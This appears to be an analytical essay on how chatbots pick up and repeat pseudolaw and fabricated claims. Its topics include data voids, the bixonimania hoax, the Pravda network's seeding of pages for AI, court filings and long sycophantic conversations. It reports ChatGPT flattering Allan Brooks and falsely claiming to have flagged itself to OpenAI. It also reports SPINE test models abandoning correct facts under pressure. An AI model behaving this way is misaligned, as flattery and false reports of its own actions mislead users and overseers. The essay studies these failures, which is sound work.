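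Orbis also objects that the benchmark's charts label the scores as detection rates, when the judges assess how a model responds. About 6 per cent of the answers in the worst category contained clear signs that the model had noticed the problem. In one, Gemini 2.0 Flash remarked that "fiduciary intensity" was not a standard legal term and then devised a way to measure it. The criticism of the label is fair, but moving all such answers to the middle category would barely change the average scores. It is also reasonable for a benchmark to reward clear corrections, since few readers in *Pushback in a Haystack* learned anything from indirect ones.

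The judges are a more serious weakness. They disagreed at least partly on 30 per cent of the answers, and their overall agreement was just below the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions. The judge from OpenAI also scored OpenAI's models about a quarter of a point higher than the other two judges did, on a scale from 0 to 2. These problems make small differences unreliable, but they could hardly explain the gap between 12 and 91 per cent.

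Even a reliable score on Gostev's questions would be only indirect evidence of how a model handles crank doctrines. The questions are new and incoherent, so a model can reject one by noticing that its terms do not belong together. No web page explains how to measure fiduciary intensity, for example. The strawman theory is old, and its steps follow from one another reasonably well. A model that looked only for incoherence could find little wrong with a question about which form to file, because thousands of words online explain the form in consistent terms.

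This difference could make crank doctrines easier or harder to reject than nonsense. Training data contains court judgments against the strawman theory, so a model may have learned why the theory fails, whereas it has to work out that a new nonsense question has no answer. But it has also learned fluent answers that support the theory. The benchmark's questions are most like a real doctrine when a guru has just coined a term, because a model without web access may not have seen the guru's explanation or a rebuttal.

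## Invented terms and live web search

A chatbot that searches the web can repeat a doctrine that was absent from its training data. In a typical system, retrieval works like this:

1. The model, or a rule set by its developer, decides whether the question needs a search.
2. The model turns the user's message into one or more search queries.
3. A search engine ranks pages against each query.
4. Software extracts the text of the top pages, splits it into passages and keeps those closest to the query.
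5. The model receives these passages along with the user's question and writes an answer, often with links.

Suppose a guru invents a "birth-bond release", and someone asks a chatbot how to file one to clear a car loan. The search query will probably include the invented term, because it is the most specific part of the question. Search engines also tend to give rare terms more weight. One standard formula is:

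weight of a term = ln(pages in the index ÷ pages that contain the term)

In an index of a billion pages, a term found on 50 pages has a weight of 16.8, while "loan" has a weight of 3.9 if it appears on 20 million. A page by one of the guru's followers would therefore easily outrank a consumer-law page about car loans. Modern engines also consider links and reputation, and many compare meanings as well as words, so a general warning about debt schemes might still appear. But they can't return an outside account of birth-bond releases, because nobody outside the group has written one.

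Michael Golebiewski of Microsoft introduced the term "data void" for this problem in 2018. He and the researcher danah boyd later described how propagandists exploit data voids by coining a phrase, filling its search results, and then encouraging people to search for it. Gurus can produce the same effect without planning to. The void shrinks once critics start using the term, as they have with "sovereign citizen". But for a term coined last month, the support ratio among the retrieved pages could be 100 per cent.

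### A disease invented as a test

Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, deliberately created a data void to show her students how text gets from the web into a chatbot's answers. In early 2024, her team invented bixonimania, a condition in which blue light from screens supposedly turns the eyelids pink. They published two blog posts about it on Medium and two papers on a preprint server, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*.

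The first paper, *Using Machine Learning to Detect Bixonimania* (Izgubljenovic, Tippet and colleagues, 2024), appeared on 26 April. It describes software that supposedly detects the condition in photographs with 92 per cent accuracy. The second, *Bixonimania* (2024), followed on 6 May and reports a randomised trial in which four weeks of blue light increased pigmentation around the eyes by 15 per cent.

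The team left many signs that the papers were fake. The lead author's name, Lazljiv Izgubljenovic, roughly means "lying loser", and his university does not exist. Both papers credit funding to the "Professor Sideshow Bob Foundation for its work in advanced trickery", and the first includes thanks to a professor at Starfleet Academy for the use of her lab aboard the USS Enterprise. The participants in the second are "fifty made-up individuals", and it reports the strongest effect in skin types Q and Z, on a scale that runs from I to VI. Both papers give the wavelength of blue light as 500 to 700 nanometres, which is the range from green to red.

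The first paper's abstract defines bixonimania in its opening words and contains the wrong wavelengths but no jokes. The admission that "this entire paper is made up" comes much later, in the results. Software that keeps only the passages closest to "What is bixonimania?" could easily give a model the abstract without the admission. The academic format may also have made models more likely to accept the false claim, as the format of a hospital note may make them more likely to accept a false recommendation.

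The table lists the answers from *Nature*'s April 2026 investigation, as reported by Smithsonian magazine and by Tangermann in *Researchers Invented a Fake Disease to Trick AI*.

| Date | Chatbot | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | Microsoft Copilot | Called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition" |
| April 2024 | Google Gemini | Said that too much blue light causes it |
| April 2024 | ChatGPT | Told users whether their symptoms might fit |
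| March 2026 | ChatGPT | Called it "probably a made-up, fringe, or pseudoscientific label" |
| A few days later | ChatGPT | Said that it was real |

Perplexity, an AI search engine, also treated the condition as real. Some of the questions named bixonimania, while others only asked about discoloured eyelids and blue light. Osmanovic Thunström told Feltman, in *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, that when she described the symptoms, the chatbot would suggest conjunctivitis and allergies first, never bixonimania. If she ruled those out and mentioned long hours at a screen, it would suggest some other conditions and eventually bixonimania. The risk was therefore much greater for someone who had already come across the word.

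### From preprint to journal

In November 2024 the hoax reached a peer-reviewed journal, *Cureus*, through *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2024). The researchers studied 250 patients with dark circles under their eyes and found that those with more severe cases spent more time at screens. Discussing this result, they called bixonimania "an emerging form" of the condition and cited the second preprint. They could hardly have read the preprint closely. An AI tool may also have suggested the reference, though nothing in the article shows this.

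Osmanovic Thunström believes the citation made chatbots more likely to treat the disease as real. That is plausible, because a search could now find support in a journal article written by people who had no part in the hoax. The two sources would seem independent, although the second had relied on the first.

*Cureus* retracted the article in March 2026, after *Nature* contacted the journal. According to Tangermann, the journal cited "three irrelevant references, including one reference to a fictitious disease" in its retraction notice. The preprint server withdrew the second paper, by the fictional Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep (2024), on 10 April, three days after *Nature*'s report and 23 months after posting it. Neither step changes copies that crawlers had already made. Gracia found that most retracted papers in one corpus had no mention of the retraction, which suggests that the *Cureus*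 sentence could remain in training data for years.

After *Nature*'s report, several chatbots began to describe bixonimania correctly. By then, news articles and a Wikipedia entry about the hoax had supplied the information that had been missing online. Few terms invented by gurus will get that much attention.

### Training data or search

Live search is a much more likely source of the first answers than Common Crawl, which Osmanovic Thunström designed the test around. Developers need months to filter a crawl, train a model on it and release the result, and in April 2024 the blog posts were only weeks old. The first preprint appeared four days before the end of that month, and the second had not yet appeared.

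A model could also have made up an answer from the prompt. The question "What is bixonimania?" implies that the disease exists, and a user who mentions eyelids and blue light has supplied most of the answer. But nothing in the word suggests blue light, so if Gemini gave its answer when asked only about the name, it had probably retrieved one of the team's pages.

By 2026, newer models could have learned about the disease in training, and search could still find the same pages. New training probably did not cause ChatGPT's reversal within a few days, but a search that ran on only one of the days, a change of model, or randomness in the chatbot's word choice could have. The case therefore does not show whether a particular later answer came from training data or from search.

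A better test would be to ask one model the same question many times, with search on and off, and record every page it retrieved. The fake papers contain details that could help trace an answer to its source, such as the claim that bixonimania affects 1 in 90,000 people. A model that gave that figure with search off would almost certainly have learned it in training. The reported answers are single examples, so they show that the hoax could work but not how often it did.

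### The Pravda network

A similar dispute concerns the Pravda network, about 150 websites that republish pro-Russian claims in dozens of languages. The sites publish millions of articles a year but attract few human readers. In early 2025, the American Sunlight Project, a non-profit that studies disinformation, suggested that the sites might be intended to get these claims into AI systems, a practice it called "LLM grooming".

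NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested this idea in March 2025. It chose 15 false claims that the network had spread and put each to ten chatbots in three ways: as a neutral question, as a question that assumed the claim was true, and as a request from someone who wanted to spread it. When asked why Ukraine's president had banned Truth Social, Donald Trump's social network, six of the ten chatbots repeated the false claim that he had.

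Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues reached a different conclusion later that year in *LLMs Grooming or Data Voids?*. They put 13 prompts to four chatbots and found few false answers. When a chatbot cited a Kremlin-linked site, it usually also warned that the source was unverified or disputed. They argue that chatbots use such pages mainly when reputable outlets have published little on the question.

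| | NewsGuard | Alyukov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | 10 | 4 |
| Answers | 450 | 416 |
| Repeated a false claim | 33% | 5% |
| Linked to the network or similar sites | 12% | 8% |

The two tests differ far more on how often chatbots repeated false claims than on how often they linked to the sites. Much of the difference in repeated claims probably comes from the prompts. Two-thirds of NewsGuard's prompts either assumed the claim was true or asked for help spreading it, and NewsGuard tested only claims that the network had promoted. Its 33 per cent is a reasonable estimate of how often chatbots repeat false claims to someone who has already met one of these stories, but a poor one for people who ask about the war in general. Alyukov and colleagues also criticise NewsGuard for not publishing all its prompts, which makes the result hard to check. NewsGuard has a commercial interest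 in the problem because it sells its data to AI companies. Alyukov and colleagues' own test used 13 prompts, which are too few to support a general rate.

The two explanations could also both be true. Someone may publish pages hoping that chatbots will use them, and chatbots may do so only when nobody else has written on the subject. Measuring the effect of the seeding would require varying the number of Pravda pages while holding the number of reliable pages constant, which neither test did. The links show that some answers involved search, but they can't be used to determine what the models had learned in training.

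A later NewsGuard audit suggests that adding web search can lead chatbots to repeat false claims more often. Between August 2024 and August 2025, the share of questions about false news claims that leading chatbots declined to answer fell from 31 per cent to zero, while the share of answers that repeated the false claim rose from 18 to 35 per cent. Many of the chatbots had gained web search during that period, which let them answer questions about recent events even when most of the available pages were unreliable.

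### Which retrieved pages models trust

When a search returns pages on both sides of a question, the answer depends on which pages the model follows. *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (Wan, Wallace and Klein, 2024) tested this with disputed yes-or-no questions, such as whether aspartame causes cancer, and web pages that supported each answer. The researchers gave models a passage from each side and recorded how often the model's answer agreed with each passage.

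The passages most relevant to the wording of the question tended to win. Passages won more often after the researchers edited them to address the question more directly. Adding scientific references or a more neutral tone made little difference, though many people would take these as signs of credibility. This would favour a guru's page, which answers the adherent's question in the adherent's own words, over a judgment that might discuss the same form only after 40 paragraphs of procedural history.

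The models in that study are now old, and the passages were not prominently labeled with their publishers. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) tested 13 open-weight models on conflicting claims attributed to different kinds of source. The models generally preferred governments and newspapers to individuals and social media accounts, but repeating the claim from the less credible source could reverse this preference.

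That weakness matters for doctrines whose followers copy one another. Developers remove most duplicates from training data, but a search can still return several copies of one affidavit from different websites. If the model treats them as separate support, five copies might outweigh a single court ruling. A search system could reduce the problem by merging near-identical passages before the model receives them, but this would miss an article that repeats a claim in new words, as the *Cureus* paper did.

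A preference for institutional sources also helps only if the institution is real. Osmanovic Thunström invented a university because she expected academic sources to carry more weight, and pseudolaw groups have long given themselves names such as "common-law court". *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026) tested twelve models and found that a source's name sometimes influenced them more than the content, even when they were prompted to ignore the name. Researchers could test whether an invented court's name has a similar effect by attributing the same pseudolegal passage to a real court, a "common-law court" and an anonymous blog, then comparing the models' answers.

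## Pseudolaw and chatbots in court

People can file a chatbot's pseudolegal letter or affidavit in court, where a judge has to deal with it. Joe McIntyre, a legal scholar at the University of South Australia, argues that pseudolaw and chatbots have a lot in common and that courts are starting to see them together. The similarities are easy to illustrate, but court records contain much less evidence that chatbots are writing pseudolaw.

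### McIntyre's comparison

In *Pareidolic Illusions of Meaning* (2025), McIntyre argues that pseudolaw and chatbot text both put form before substance. Pseudolaw imitates the language and rituals of legal argument, a language model imitates human writing, and users mistake both for the real thing.

barnoldlaw's *Pseudolaw and GenAI* (2025), which reprints the opening of a later article by McIntyre, includes an example from the Australian case *Georganas v Georganas*. Someone in the public gallery told the judge to stand down, announced that the judge was under arrest for treason, and added an accusation of "trading in necromancy". The speech sounded roughly like an arrest, but a spectator cannot arrest a judge by announcing it.

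McIntyre draws four implications from the comparison:

1. People find patterns in vague material, as when they see a face in a cloud. Pseudolaw and chatbots both benefit from this tendency, called pareidolia, because users find legal meaning in text that has none.
2. People treat confidence as a sign of competence, and both kinds of text sound confident.
3. Both succeed when the form of a document matters more than its content.
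4. Both depend on magical thinking by users who want the promise to be real.

McIntyre proposes literacy as the remedy, arguing that users can see through the illusion only if they know enough about law and the technology. Such literacy would probably help the people Hobbs calls naive self-represented litigants, who find pseudolaw through online searches and can't tell it from real legal information. In *Pivotto v Queensland Police Service*, a woman had copied pseudolegal arguments from a website into her letters to the police. She could not explain what they meant, and she told the tribunal she had received poor legal advice. The tribunal accepted that she was naive and set aside the decision to revoke her weapons licence.

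Literacy would help less with the litigants Hobbs calls mercenaries, who use pseudolegal arguments to gain an advantage and don't care about the theory. It may also help little with committed adherents, since pseudolaw gives them an explanation for their troubles and supporters who come to court with them.

The main weakness of the comparison is that a resemblance between pseudolaw and chatbot text does not show that chatbots reproduce pseudolaw. A model uses the same process to write a correct summary of consumer law and an affidavit about a strawman, and both may sound equally confident. McIntyre's four implications are mostly about users. They explain why someone might believe a bad answer, but they do not predict which bad answers a model will give.

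They fit invented citations better than they fit pseudolaw. A citation to a case that doesn't exist has the right form but no substance, whereas pseudolegal arguments usually cite real sources, such as Magna Carta or a national constitution, and draw absurd conclusions from them.

Some evidence suggests that the first implication applies to models too. *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) gave people and models two tasks that tested whether they inferred correlations where there were none, and a third about conspiracy beliefs. Across the three tasks, most of the models were more prone than people to infer false patterns. That might make a model more likely to accept a theory in which every official form hides a contract, but none of the tasks involved drafting or judging a legal argument.

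### What judges have found

McIntyre also says that litigants increasingly use language models to write their filings and even to answer judges in real time, according to a press release from his university (UniSA, 2025). He warns that AI combined with pseudolaw could "turbocharge" misinformation in court. The release cites no court judgment as an example.

To confirm a case of AI-written pseudolaw, a court would have to conclude both that the argument was pseudolegal and that a chatbot wrote it. Judges in several countries have reached one of these conclusions, but it is hard to find a case in which a judge reached both about the same document.

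Most of the findings about AI concern invented citations. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher, keeps a public database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material made up by AI, and it had reached 1,312 cases by May 2026. It records whether the false material was a case, a quotation or a legal rule, but has no category for pseudolaw. It includes lawyers and judges as well as people representing themselves. In July 2025, for example, two American judges withdrew rulings that contained AI errors, and later blamed an intern and a law clerk.

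The table gives one case from each of five countries. The Canadian, American and British cases come from Charlotin's database.

| Case | Country | Evidence of AI | Evidence of pseudolaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application to annul a bankruptcy | Australia | Court found that the debtor used it | None reported |
| *Moradi v. British Columbia (Human Rights Tribunal)*, 2025 | Canada | Database names ChatGPT as the source of three invented cases | None reported |
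| *Everett J. Prescott v. Beall*, 2025 | United States | Litigant admitted using it | None reported |
| *The Father v The Mother*, 2025 | Britain | Judge thought that AI had apparently invented the cases cited | None reported |
| *Foley v ASB Bank*, 2026 | New Zealand | None reported | Courts rejected a "sovereign citizen" defence |

The Australian case shows how easily a reader could confuse the two problems. The Federal Court of Australia found that a debtor had used generative AI for written and oral submissions, which supports McIntyre's statement that people use chatbots for oral argument. The submissions cited cases, legislation and court rules that did not exist, and the court called the submissions misconceived or irrelevant. But "misconceived" does not mean pseudolegal, because a debtor can misunderstand bankruptcy law without believing in a rival legal system.

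In *Foley*, a High Court judge called the debtor's defences "legal nonsense", and the Court of Appeal later struck out his appeal as an abuse of process, according to The Lawyer Mag's *Court of Appeal rejects 'sovereign citizen' defence in bank debt claims*. He had no lawyer but had a McKenzie friend, a lay helper who may assist a litigant in court. His arguments could have come from the helper, a guru, a website or a chatbot.

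Courts would rarely make both findings even if AI-written pseudolaw were common. A judge can reject a pseudolegal argument without asking who wrote it. The usual clue to AI use, a citation to a case that does not exist, may be missing when the argument relies on Magna Carta. Hobbs also points out that pseudolaw appears mostly in lower courts, which do not routinely publish their judgments. The lack of published findings is therefore only weak evidence that chatbots seldom write pseudolaw.

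Judges who suspect that a filing was written with AI often can't confirm it. The Decoder's *Judges slam lawyers and litigants for submitting AI-generated nonsense in Australian courts* describes judges who relied on clues such as false citations and distinctive phrasing. In one case, a legal representative filed 600 pages of "rambling, repetitive, nonsensical" material. Long, incoherent filings are weak evidence of AI use in pseudolaw cases, because adherents were already submitting many of them before chatbots existed.

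Questioning the litigant may not help either. In the American case *Deleman v. HighLevel*, which is in Charlotin's database, a litigant who admitted using AI said he had read the cases he cited. The judge doubted this because the litigant did not seem to know the word "consideration", a basic contract-law term for what each side gives in return. The same test would not distinguish a chatbot's pseudolaw from a guru's, since Pivotto could not explain what she had copied from a website either.

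Some judges have commented separately on pseudolaw and on litigants' use of AI. Andrew Bell, the chief justice of New South Wales, said in 2024 that the sovereign-citizen movement had "ballooned" during the pandemic. In *May v Costaras* (2025), quoted in the barristers' journal Hearsay, he wrote that unchecked AI use causes worse problems when litigants have no lawyer. Neither remark is a finding that a chatbot had written a pseudolegal argument.

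### The rise in self-represented cases

Much better data exist on how many people go to court without a lawyer. *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) analysed more than 4.5 million civil cases in US federal courts, excluding those brought by prisoners. From the 2005 to the 2022 fiscal year, about 11 per cent of cases involved a self-represented, or "pro se", party. The share was 11.4 per cent in 2023, then rose to 14.5 per cent in 2024 and 16.8 per cent in 2025. The number of pro se cases grew from an average of about 23,200 a year to 41,490. *Spike in Pro Se Filings* (eDiscovery Today, 2026) reports 29,323 for 2026, as of May.

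The increase came from self-represented plaintiffs, who brought an average of 19,705 cases a year from 2015 to 2022 and 39,167 in 2025, while the number of cases with only a self-represented defendant fell from 4,650 to 3,896. Growth was concentrated in types of case where many people had already represented themselves, such as civil rights and foreclosure. The self-represented share hardly changed in fields such as patents and product liability. In all but six states, there were more self-represented cases in 2025 than in any year from 2005 to 2022.

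Shah and Levy then ran an AI-text detector on a random sample of 1,600 complaints, the documents that start a lawsuit, from 2019 to 2026. It flagged only one of the 800 complaints from before ChatGPT's spread, which suggests that false alarms are rare. The share it flagged rose from 1.0 per cent in 2023 to 18.0 per cent in early 2026. If they sampled about 200 complaints for each year, the 2026 figure has a margin of error of about 5 percentage points.

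The timing is consistent with AI causing the increase but does not prove it. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* criticises the paper for concluding that AI is driving the rise when it cannot show this. But Shah and Levy say that they do not identify a causal effect, because everyone got access to the same tools at once, leaving no unaffected group for comparison. They claim only that the break after 2022 is hard to explain without AI.

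A second study, *The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026), found almost the same increase. In about 2.8 million filings, the share of cases with a self-represented plaintiff rose from 11.33 to 16.94 per cent, and the rise remained after adjustments for earlier trends and other factors. The increase itself is therefore fairly well established, though both studies rely on federal records and would share any errors in them.

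Neither result measures pseudolaw. Shah and Levy used federal records that sort cases by type of suit, so a homeowner who says the bank miscalculated the interest gets the same foreclosure code as one who says "accepted for value" paid off the mortgage. The detector estimates whether AI wrote a complaint, not whether the complaint's legal theory exists in law. The sample also appears to include complaints by lawyers, so the 18 per cent figure is not specific to self-represented people.

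The study also uses federal data, which leaves out many of the courts where people use pseudolaw. Hobbs reports that pseudolaw in Australia is especially common in traffic, family, bankruptcy and repossession cases. Americans mostly contest traffic fines and family matters in state and local courts, which handle over 90 per cent of the country's civil litigation. People who turn to pseudolaw over a fine or a debt are often defendants, and self-represented defendants became slightly less common in the federal data.

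The study suggests that AI-assisted litigants may create more work. Self-represented cases took about as long to finish as before, but the average number of docket entries (filings, orders and other recorded events) in the first 180 days rose from 16.9 per case before the spread of AI to 23.3 by mid-2025. In MLex's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*, Levy said it is still very rare for a self-represented litigant to win.

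### Two rival hypotheses

Chatbots might make pseudolaw cheaper and more fluent. One guru, David Wynn-Miller, reportedly took in hundreds of thousands of dollars from a few weeks of seminars in Australia in 2010. A free chatbot can write the kind of document gurus sell, adapt it to the user's bill, and remove the mistakes that make homemade pseudolaw easy to recognise.

A New Zealand example from Stephen Young and Hobbs, which barnoldlaw reprints, shows why the volume of pseudolegal letters matters. In May 2024 Hamilton City Council received a letter arguing that the council was acting criminally by putting fluoride in the water without the writer's consent. The letter was almost entirely wrong about the law, but the council had to reply because the writer had sent it as an official information request. If a chatbot let the same person send ten such letters in an afternoon, the council would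 have to answer all ten.

Cases outside pseudolaw show that chatbots can have this effect. TechSpot describes a man named Sauve whose handwritten claim for $275,000 failed in under a month because the court had no jurisdiction. Three months later, with help from ChatGPT and Claude, he submitted a neatly typed complaint and 50 additional filings. The court dismissed that case too, but staff had to process every document first. In another case, a lawyer told Futurism that a couple using AI submitted up to 12 filings a day, many of them accusing the opposing lawyers of fraud.

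Chatbots may instead steer would-be adherents toward ordinary legal argument. Hobbs says most people turn to pseudolaw because they have a practical problem, such as a fine they can't pay, and few affordable ways to solve it. More than a quarter of Australians have a substantial legal problem each year, but only 3 or 4 per cent of these disputes are resolved through the justice system, even indirectly. Someone who would once have searched the web and found a guru may now ask a chatbot and learn about payment plans or how to contest the fine.

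No pseudolegal argument has ever won anywhere, but ordinary legal arguments written with a chatbot's help sometimes succeed. Amr Abouelmagd used ChatGPT, along with advice from friends and court clerks, to write motions in an international custody dispute. Bloomberg Law's *Do-It-Yourself Lawsuits Aided by AI Are Clogging US Courts* (2026) reports that he won an order from Justice Sonia Sotomayor of the US Supreme Court in December 2025. One success among tens of thousands of cases is little evidence of how the average user fares.

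Steering people away from pseudolaw would not necessarily keep hopeless cases out of court. *GPT, Esquire* (Pierga, 2026) describes a lawsuit in which the insurer Nippon Life accuses OpenAI of practising law without a licence. Nippon alleges that ChatGPT induced a former employee, who had already settled her disability claim, to file a frivolous suit. If these allegations are true, a chatbot can encourage a hopeless case using entirely conventional legal ideas.

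Both hypotheses could be right about different people. A model has no reason to bring up the strawman theory when someone asks how to fight a parking fine, but someone who asks for an affidavit of "living man" status has already chosen the theory and wants help with the wording. If models respond to these prompts as they do to medical ones, they would mostly steer the first person toward ordinary law and too often help the second with the affidavit. The overall effect would then depend on how many adherents are already committed.

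Hobbs argues that people who have paid a guru are more likely to persist with pseudolaw, because even a small purchase turns curiosity into commitment. Free pseudolaw from a chatbot might therefore attract more people but leave them less committed. It could also hurt the gurus' business, although gurus can use chatbots to write new courses.

The recent growth of pseudolaw can also be explained without AI. Hobbs lists four causes, none of them AI: personal hardship, a feeling of empowerment, failings in the legal system, and the business of selling scripts. The growth had begun before ChatGPT's release.

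### How to tell them apart

The most useful data would come from a random sample of lower-court filings from before and after ChatGPT's release. Legally trained readers would mark which filings contain pseudolaw. Filings are better than judgments because many cases end without a published judgment.

Researchers would have to report both the number of pseudolegal filings and their share of the total. Suppose that pseudolaw once appeared in 2 per cent of 23,200 self-represented cases and now appears in 1.5 per cent of 41,490. The number would have risen from 464 to about 622, even though the share had fallen by a quarter. Chatbots could have caused that fall by steering many people away from pseudolaw, or by bringing in new litigants who were never interested in it.

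To separate those explanations, researchers could compare first-time litigants with people who had filed pseudolaw before. If chatbots steer newcomers toward ordinary law, pseudolaw should become less common among first-time litigants with similar problems, such as unpaid fines. If chatbots make pseudolaw easier to produce, previous filers should file more documents per case. Researchers could then use an AI detector to check whether the extra documents were AI-written, since a large number of filings doesn't by itself show that a chatbot was involved. Hobbs describes a man in Port Augusta, South Australia, who tried to prosecute 11 parties for 372 alleged offences over some planning decisions, and nothing in that account involves AI.

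A count based on Rooke's telltale signs would miss filings in which a chatbot had replaced the odd punctuation and stock phrases with competent legal English. The count could then fall even as pseudolaw became more common, so human readers would need to check a sample of filings without the signs.

Chat records would be even better evidence, because they show what a person asked for and what the model suggested. Researchers could use them to distinguish an adherent who began with a neutral question and received a pseudolegal answer from one who pasted in a guru's template and asked for better grammar. These records are hard to get. The couple in Futurism's account refused to share their prompts, saying they were building a "proprietary" AI framework. AI companies hold such records for millions of users and could publish totals without identifying anyone.

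A laboratory test would be much easier, but nobody appears to have published one that gives chatbots pseudolegal prompts and grades the answers. BullshitBench's legal questions use newly invented nonsense rather than existing pseudolaw. In *Sure, I Can Draft a Complaint! LLM Hallucination in Pro Se Litigation*, Murphy had five models draft complaints for self-represented plaintiffs and checked the drafts for accuracy, but they covered ordinary topics such as housing, family law and personal injury.

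*Sycophants in the Courtroom* (2026) comes closer because it uses misleading legal text. A model rewrote legal passages to make a wrong answer seem more plausible, for example by changing a rule's effective date or who it covered. The instructions prohibited stating the wrong answer directly and required the passage to remain a valid legal context. Pseudolegal texts, by contrast, state their false conclusions openly and take their rules from outside the legal system. A model could do well on one kind of text and badly on the other, so a direct test would need prompts built from real pseudolegal claims, each matched with an ordinary legal question about the same bill or fine.

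## Long conversations that build or defend a theory

Most of the experiments described so far gave a model one prompt and recorded one answer. In a conversation, the chatbot's software sends the model the earlier messages and answers along with each new message, so the model estimates

P(answer n | message 1, answer 1, …, answer n − 1, message n)

Once a chatbot adopts a term in one answer, that term becomes part of the text the model continues and helps determine its next answer. A user and a chatbot can build a vocabulary this way in an evening, without any web page to draw on, whereas pseudolaw's adherents took decades to build theirs.

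### How a private vocabulary grows

Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether clocks run slower near heavy objects because time is "thicker" there. They do run slower, so a friendly answer might accept "thicker" as a helpful picture. The user then asks for an equation, and the model writes that thickness equals k × mass ÷ distance. This is the standard approximation for how much gravity slows a clock, but with an unknown constant, k, in place of the known one.

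The user then asks whether thick time could explain why stars at the edges of galaxies orbit faster than the visible matter can account for. Most physicists attribute this to dark matter. The model now calls the idea "the thick-time framework" and suggests choosing k to fit the stars at the edge of one galaxy. The fit is guaranteed, because k can take any value. But the user notices that with such a large k, the clocks on navigation satellites would be badly wrong. The model suggests that planets have "thickness shielding", which cancels the effect near them. Finally, the user asks for a paper, and the model writes one with an abstract, definitions and numbered equations.

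Each answer follows sensibly from the conversation before it, but the only observation that could have refuted the theory led to a new term instead. If the user writes 30 words at a time and the model 300, after 20 exchanges the user has written 600 words and the model 6,000, so most of the words influencing the next answer are the model's own. If models infer a text's source from its wording, the conversation would look less like a question from a curious outsider as it grew.

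Early assumptions can also cause problems in ordinary tasks. *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability* (2026) cites Laban and colleagues' finding that models given incomplete requests make premature assumptions, which compound over later turns.

### Allan Brooks and "chronoarithmics"

In August 2025 the *New York Times* reconstructed how Allan Brooks, a small-business owner in Canada with no history of mental illness, came to believe that he had discovered a new kind of mathematics. Within a month, he spent about 300 hours talking to ChatGPT, in a conversation of more than a million words. He became convinced that the world's technological infrastructure was in imminent danger and that its fate depended on him.

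According to Futurism, Brooks asked ChatGPT to help him find another name for the theory because "temporal math" was already taken, and they settled on "chronoarithmics". ChatGPT then offered to start "framing the core principles under this new name".

Brooks tried to check whether the theory was real by asking the model for an honest opinion more than 50 times. When he asked whether he sounded delusional, the reply began "Not even remotely crazy". But the model was answering from a conversation that already treated the theory as a discovery, so asking again did not give him an independent opinion. Nolan (2025), in *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation*, reports that Google's Gemini eventually helped him stop believing the theory. It is unclear from this case whether it mattered more that Gemini was a different model or that it had not taken part in the long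 conversation.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, read the whole transcript with Brooks's permission and ran it through classifiers that OpenAI had developed during research with MIT. Landymore, in *Former OpenAI Employee Horrified by How ChatGPT Is Driving Users Into Psychosis*, reports that the classifiers flagged more than 85 per cent of ChatGPT's messages to Brooks for "unwavering agreement" and more than 90 per cent for affirming his "uniqueness". Landymore gives no figures for ordinary chats. A chatbot presumably agrees with much of what people write in those too, though that would not explain the uniqueness figure as easily.

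After Brooks realised that the theory was false, he told ChatGPT to report itself to OpenAI. ChatGPT replied that it had submitted "multiple critical flags" and that staff would review the session, but it could not submit such flags. Although Adler had worked at OpenAI for four years, he found the claims so convincing that he asked the company whether it had added the feature. The model may have been continuing Brooks's new story as it had continued the old one, using terms from content moderation instead of terms from mathematics.

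OpenAI told Nolan that Brooks had used an earlier version of ChatGPT and that the company had since improved the chatbot's responses to people in distress. Nolan cites an estimate of at least 17 reported cases of delusional spirals after long chats. Landymore describes a man who went to hospital several times after ChatGPT convinced him that he could bend time and had made a breakthrough in faster-than-light travel. Michigan Public (2026) interviewed another user, James, who still believed he had to rescue his chatbot when he read about Brooks and recognised his own experience. These reports can't show how common such spirals are, because people whose long chats end uneventfully rarely contact newspapers.

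### Tests of long conversations

*SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested how long models keep to a correct position when a user won't accept it. The test used 100 questions that contain a false assumption, such as the idea that traffic lights detect cars by weight, and 100 requests for advice that rest on a stereotype. A second model played a confident but mistaken user. After reading each answer, it chose one of 24 tactics and wrote a one-sentence challenge, for up to 25 turns. A judge model recorded a collapse when the tested model asserted the false claim as a general truth in its own voice.

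| Model | False assumptions, by turn 5 | By turn 10 | By turn 25 | Stereotypes, by turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 93% | 97% | 62% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 76% | 92% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 62% | 74% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 45% | 65% | 20% |

The results for false assumptions include 2 to 8 questions per model where the first answer already lacked the correct fact. The tested models were recent when Tang and colleagues published the test in September 2026, but companies have since released newer ones. Gemini did worst, although an earlier version had helped Brooks. That makes it a little more likely that starting a fresh conversation helped him, rather than switching to a more sceptical model.

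Longer conversations led to more collapses, but this does not prove that each turn weakened the model further, because a model that faces 25 challenges has more chances to fail than one that faces five. GPT-5.6 Terra still held its position on 75 questions after turn 5 and collapsed on 20 of them (27 per cent) in the next five turns. Of the 42 questions left after turn 20, it collapsed on 7 (17 per cent) in the last five. Claude's rate fell from 34 to 7 per cent over the same periods. These rates might be expected to rise if the pressure were building up, but the questions on which a model is weakest drop out first, which could hide such an effect.

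The models often gave in while their written reasoning still contained the correct fact. For the false assumptions, this happened in 83 per cent of the collapses by Gemini and DeepSeek that had reasoning to examine, and in half of Claude's. When DeepSeek gave in at turn 12 of the conversation about traffic lights, its reasoning described agreement as a lie and included a plan to add a correction, but the answer left the correction out. Teaching a model why the strawman theory fails may therefore not be enough to keep it from giving in to a persistent adherent.

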